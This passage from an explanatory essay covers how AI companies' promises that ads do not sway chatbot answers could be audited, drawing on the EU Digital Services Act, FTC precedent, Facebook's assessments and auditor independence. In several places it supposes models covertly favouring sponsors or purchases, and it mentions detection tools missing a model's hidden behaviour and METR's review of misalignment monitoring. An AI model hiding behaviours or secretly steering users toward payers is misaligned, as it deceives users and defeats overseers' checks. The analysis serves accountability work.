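The exceptions are probably the most useful part for a reader, because they show that the model could still have learned to favor sponsors during training. The last sentence also shows that the auditor barely tested small advertisers.

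Suppose Northfield claims instead that it "maintains appropriate safeguards to prevent advertising from unduly influencing answers, in line with its policies". One of its engineers has moved hotels that pay a commission up the search results. Removing the payment data would change the results, so the claim would fail under the specimen's criteria. Under the vague wording, the auditor checks whether safeguards exist and whether staff follow the policy. If the policy classes commissions as "partner quality" rather than advertising, the claim passes. The report could have the same signature, level of assurance and number of replayed requests as one based on the specimen's criteria, but the words "appropriate" and "unduly" would let the company decide what counts as a breach.

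Some claims are too broad for reasonable assurance, however good the criteria. An auditor could confirm that a company's list of training signals matches its records and contains no clicks or purchases. Confirming that the finished model has no commercial preference is much harder, since even the best tool Sheshadri and colleagues tried missed a model's hidden behaviour 42% of the time. A company could therefore obtain an honest attestation for the easiest part of its promise and present it as covering the whole promise.

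### The European audit of ChatGPT

The EU requires yearly audits of the largest online services, and ChatGPT will soon be subject to them. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The Commission's announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and gives OpenAI until about January 2027 to meet the additional duties.

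Under the European Commission's audit rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the first audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor must finish within a year of that start. OpenAI's first report is therefore due by about January 2028. The company then has up to three months to publish it. By then, ChatGPT will have carried ads for about two years.

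The auditor will have far better access than any outside tester. OpenAI must provide the data, documents, computer systems and staff that the audit requires, and it may not interfere with the choice of samples. The auditor must aim for reasonable assurance, which the regulation defines as "high but not absolute". For each duty, the auditor must reach a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative.

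#### Whether the audit covers answer independence

The DSA contains no rule that ads may not influence an assistant's answers. Its auditors check only the duties in one chapter of the law and any commitments a company has made under official codes of conduct, so a promise on OpenAI's website falls outside the audit. Article 26 requires companies to label each ad and name who paid for it. PPC Land lists this among the rules that now apply to ChatGPT, but the text published by the Council of the European Union applies the article only to "online platforms", such as social networks, and not to search engines. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is both a search engine and an online platform. If the Commission agreed, the labelling rule would apply, but it would still not cover a model that OpenAI had made to favour profitable subjects without any advertiser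 paying for it.

The audit could cover answer independence through the yearly risk assessment. OpenAI must assess systemic risks to consumer protection, among other things, and consider how its systems for selecting and presenting ads affect them. If OpenAI listed commercial influence on answers as such a risk, the auditor would examine how well it had assessed and reduced that risk. If OpenAI left it out, the auditor could conclude that it should have been listed. But OpenAI makes the initial list, and the risk has to be systemic. A preference for certain drugs might qualify, because OpenAI must also assess systemic risks to public health.

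Codes of conduct are a more direct route. The yearly audit covers any commitment a company makes under the DSA's codes for online advertising, so if OpenAI put answer independence into such a code, an auditor would have to test it. OpenAI does not appear to have done this, but it would be an inexpensive way to show that its commitment is sincere.

EU consumer law separately forbids companies from hiding that a business paid for a higher place in search results. Authorities enforce this ban when they suspect a breach, and the law does not require a yearly audit.

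#### Whether the audit covers the chat

OpenAI declared 159.1 million users for ChatGPT's search function, but many ChatGPT conversations involve no search. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the designation may leave most of these conversations outside the DSA. For example, a request for the names of the candidates in a local election should be covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. By the same reasoning, a web search for mattresses would be covered, but advice about back pain that the model gives from its training might not be. Much of the influence that is hardest to notice, such as treating a purchase as the natural solution, could occur in conversations without a search.

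Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are more hopeful. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as one. Even if it doesn't, they argue, how a company trains a model affects the information its search function gives people. The Commission has said it will have the power to investigate related systems, and under its audit regulation, auditors may have to examine chat functions built on language models. These are good reasons to expect some coverage of the chat function, but the question will remain open until the Commission or a court decides it.

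#### The ad repository and researchers' access

OpenAI will also have to publish a searchable repository of the ads it shows in the EU. For each ad it must give the content, the advertiser, who paid, the dates, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached, and keep the entry for a year after the ad last appeared. Testers who compare answers before and after a campaign would then have reliable dates. The repository won't include the conversations in which the ads appeared, so it cannot by itself show that ads influenced answers. A company can also run its repository badly. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for failures that included its ad repository.

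Researchers vetted by the authorities can request internal data to study systemic risks. Other researchers have a right to the service's publicly accessible data, but this will help them less with ChatGPT than with a social network, because most ChatGPT conversations are private. Vetted access may be slow to produce results. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and that the applicants withdrew six.

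### What earlier European audits found

In the first year of audits, auditors reported on 19 services and reached at least one negative conclusion about every service except Wikipedia, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). In the second year, KPMG, an accounting firm that performs these audits, counted negative overall opinions for 19 of 21 services.

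But KPMG (2026) found that 79% of the individual conclusions were positive in the second year and only 6% negative, compared with 72% and 11% in the first. The overall opinions look much worse because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. If an auditor reached 50 conclusions about a service, each with an independent 6% chance of being negative, the overall opinion would be negative about 95% of the time. For anyone who wants to know about ChatGPT's ads, the conclusions on the relevant duties are therefore more informative than the overall opinion.

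An auditor's conclusions depend on the criteria, which the auditor must base on the company's own benchmarks. In the first audit of YouTube, Google was responsible for selecting the requirements, interpreting the law and developing benchmarks where needed. An auditor who thinks a benchmark is poor can add a comment, but must still give a positive conclusion if the company has met it. If OpenAI's benchmark for keeping ads from influencing answers were that ads run on separate systems, the company could pass the audit without anyone looking at its launch metrics.

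When auditors lack shared criteria, they can reach the same conclusion through different tests. For example, platforms must let influencers declare that a post is advertising, and must show that declaration to other users. *DSA Audits*, by the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, compared the audit reports on eight platforms. The auditors interpreted this duty differently and tested it with different degrees of rigour, yet they found all eight platforms compliant. Someone who read only one of the reports would have had no reason to suspect these differences.

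X's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024) states its limits more openly, which is more useful than a pass based on weak evidence. It leaves out every duty for which the auditor had too little evidence to give any level of assurance, and it answers "No" to whether the assessment is complete.

### When a false promise breaks American law

The United States has no equivalent yearly audit, but a false promise about ads could be illegal there. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

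The FTC would judge the claim "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" by how a reasonable user would understand it. If users take it to mean that revenue does not shape the answers, the FTC could find it deceptive even if it were true in a narrower sense. The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. OpenAI should therefore already have evidence for its promise, and the FTC could ask to see it.

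The closest precedents concern search engines. In 2002, after a complaint from the consumer group Commercial Alert, FTC staff advised search companies to clearly distinguish paid results from unpaid ones. In 2013, staff wrote to 24 companies because the labels and shading that marked ads had become harder to notice. They explained that people expect a search engine to rank unpaid results by relevance, not by payment. They also wrote that a voice assistant reading results aloud should say which ones are paid.

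The letters are staff guidance and do not bind a court, but their reasoning applies easily to a chatbot that recommends a hotel because the hotel paid. In a 2023 blog post on generative AI, FTC staff wrote that people should know if an answer steers them to a product because of a commercial relationship. The reasoning is harder to apply to a model that learned in training to suggest more purchases of every kind, because no one paid for any particular recommendation and there is nothing obvious to label. The FTC would have to argue that the promise itself was false, and it would need the training records to prove it.

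The FTC can compel companies to hand over such records. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Neither report mentions advertising as a subject of the inquiry.

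The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It typically obtains an order instead, and the company then faces penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of it. Many orders also require regular assessments by an outside professional, though the best-known example, Facebook's, did not work well.

### The assessments of Facebook

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy. The settlement, which became final in August 2012, required Facebook to run a privacy programme and to have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC.

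Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at the University of Cambridge, built a personality quiz that ran on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it, and it also collected data about their friends, up to 87 million people in all. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. After The Guardian reported this in December 2015, Facebook asked those involved to delete the data but did not tell the affected users.

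PwC's next assessment covered February 2015 to February 2017, which included the month of the Guardian's story. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to provide reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. The public learned the scale of the leak in March 2018.

PwC could reach that conclusion because it assessed Facebook's programme against controls that Facebook had described. A company can require every developer to accept its data policy, and an auditor can confirm that it does, without either learning what developers then do with the data. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray argued that such assessments often rested on the company's own statements and were much weaker than the word "audit" suggests.

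The New York Times reported in November 2018 that PwC, in its first assessment in 2013, had examined Facebook's data-sharing with Microsoft and the maker of the BlackBerry phone. PwC found only "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether these partners followed its rules. Facebook passed anyway, and the finding was redacted from the public copy. The FTC had the full version, so it shared responsibility for the failure.

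In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle new charges, and the FTC changed the terms of the assessments. The FTC now has to approve the assessor, who must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently and may not rely primarily on what management says. An auditor checking a promise to keep commercial systems separate from an assistant's answers needs the same rule, because an engineers' diagram of separate systems is no better evidence than Facebook's description of its controls was.

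### Evidence that the public cannot see

Much of the evidence for a separation promise, including contracts, ranking code and users' conversations, would have to stay confidential. METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic, published in October 2026, shows how an outside reviewer can help. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour their developers did not intend. METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

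METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

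A simple pass would conceal the reason for a favourable conclusion, and that reason determines how long the conclusion is likely to hold. If a reviewer decided that ads did not influence ChatGPT's answers mainly because the ad business was still small, users would have little assurance about the following year. They would have much more if the reviewer found that the ad team had asked for changes and the model team had refused them.

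METR's review is an expert judgement rather than an attestation against fixed criteria, so another reviewer might weigh the same evidence differently. Readers also have to trust METR's account of examples they can't see. A reviewer depends on staff who feel free to talk, which is one reason the dispute over what OpenAI's dismissed researchers told METR matters here.

In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, proposed a more formal system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) calls for outside auditors to verify AI companies' safety and security claims, using extensive, secure access to confidential information. It defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they check continuously, with methods meant to work even if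 the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for developers of the most capable models, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

These levels also reflect how much the auditor has to take on trust, which the accountants' two levels do not capture well. The fictional auditor of Northfield AI gave reasonable assurance but relied on the company to supply a complete log. If Northfield had kept some requests out of the log from the beginning, the replay would have found nothing. An auditor at AVERI's fourth level would need an independent way to detect the missing requests. AVERI's proposal is about safety and security, so somebody would have to extend it to advertising, but an advertising audit would need much the same access.

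### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the DSA, the company chooses and pays its auditor. The law tries to limit the resulting conflict of interest. The auditor may not sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. It may not audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result.

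These rules don't prevent a company from replacing an auditor it dislikes. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, wrote a relatively critical report, with negative opinions in areas that the European Commission was investigating. X then hired a different firm. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) notes that of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. X may have had other reasons, but the change may still make auditors who want to keep their clients less willing to criticize them.

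The choice of auditors is also narrow. EY audited five of the eight social media platforms in the first round of Digital Services Act (DSA) audits, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), which found the reports repetitive and not very ambitious. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* adds that many of the large accounting firms already had relationships with the platforms.

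The best evidence on whether this matters comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

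The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. A chimney reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about a launch metric. Still, AI companies that make separation promises could copy the arrangement by paying into a common fund. A regulator or independent body could then assign auditors from an approved list and have a second auditor repeat part of the work. Replaying a sample of requests is well suited to this because two competent auditors should get the same result.

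A reviewer that refuses payment can still depend on the company it reviews. METR has generally declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs them to grant access, and a company can decline to invite a critic back. A legal right of access, like the one auditors have under the EU's Digital Services Act, reduces that dependence better than any rule about fees.

### When an attestation expires

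An attestation describes a product during a past period, and ChatGPT's ad business changed quickly in 2026. The table shows how later changes would have made even a flawless auditor's report on the first month of the test, February, out of date.

| Change during 2026 | Why the February report would not cover it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI changed its rules on which ads it accepts four times between March and August, and now allows some health and finance ads | It gained a financial interest in answers on subjects that the auditor had less reason to test |
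| Its description of ad ranking went from putting the most relevant ad first to "expected relevance and outcomes", with bids also taken into account | Predicting outcomes requires data on which conversations lead to clicks or sales, and that data could reach the people who design or train the model |
| It began testing Sponsored Agents in September | Users can now talk to a sponsor's agent inside the product |
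| It launched ChatGPT Wallet in November | A future fee on purchases could create an interest on a plan without ads |

None of these changes is evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, and some are ordinary steps for a growing business. But the wording of the promise hardly changed, so a user who saw the February report in December could easily have thought it still applied. For example, test questions about shoes and hotels might have been adequate in February, but by autumn, with the new health ads, they would have missed some of the answers in which influence could do the most harm.

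A single-day inspection once a year would have only a one-in-four chance of falling during a three-month breach that began at a random time. Inspecting every three months would catch nearly all such breaches, but so would one thorough yearly review of complete logs, since the auditor could find a breach after it had ended. The logs therefore matter more than the number of visits, provided the company can't alter them.

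A sensible schedule would include a full audit each year, automatic replays throughout the year, and a smaller check before each major change. A new model needs a new check of its training, because the previous attestation covered different weights. The attestation should list the changes that end its validity, such as a new model, ad format or source of payment, or a new type of data used to rank ads. If the company makes one of these changes without a new check, the auditor should publicly withdraw the attestation, because users are unlikely to notice the change.
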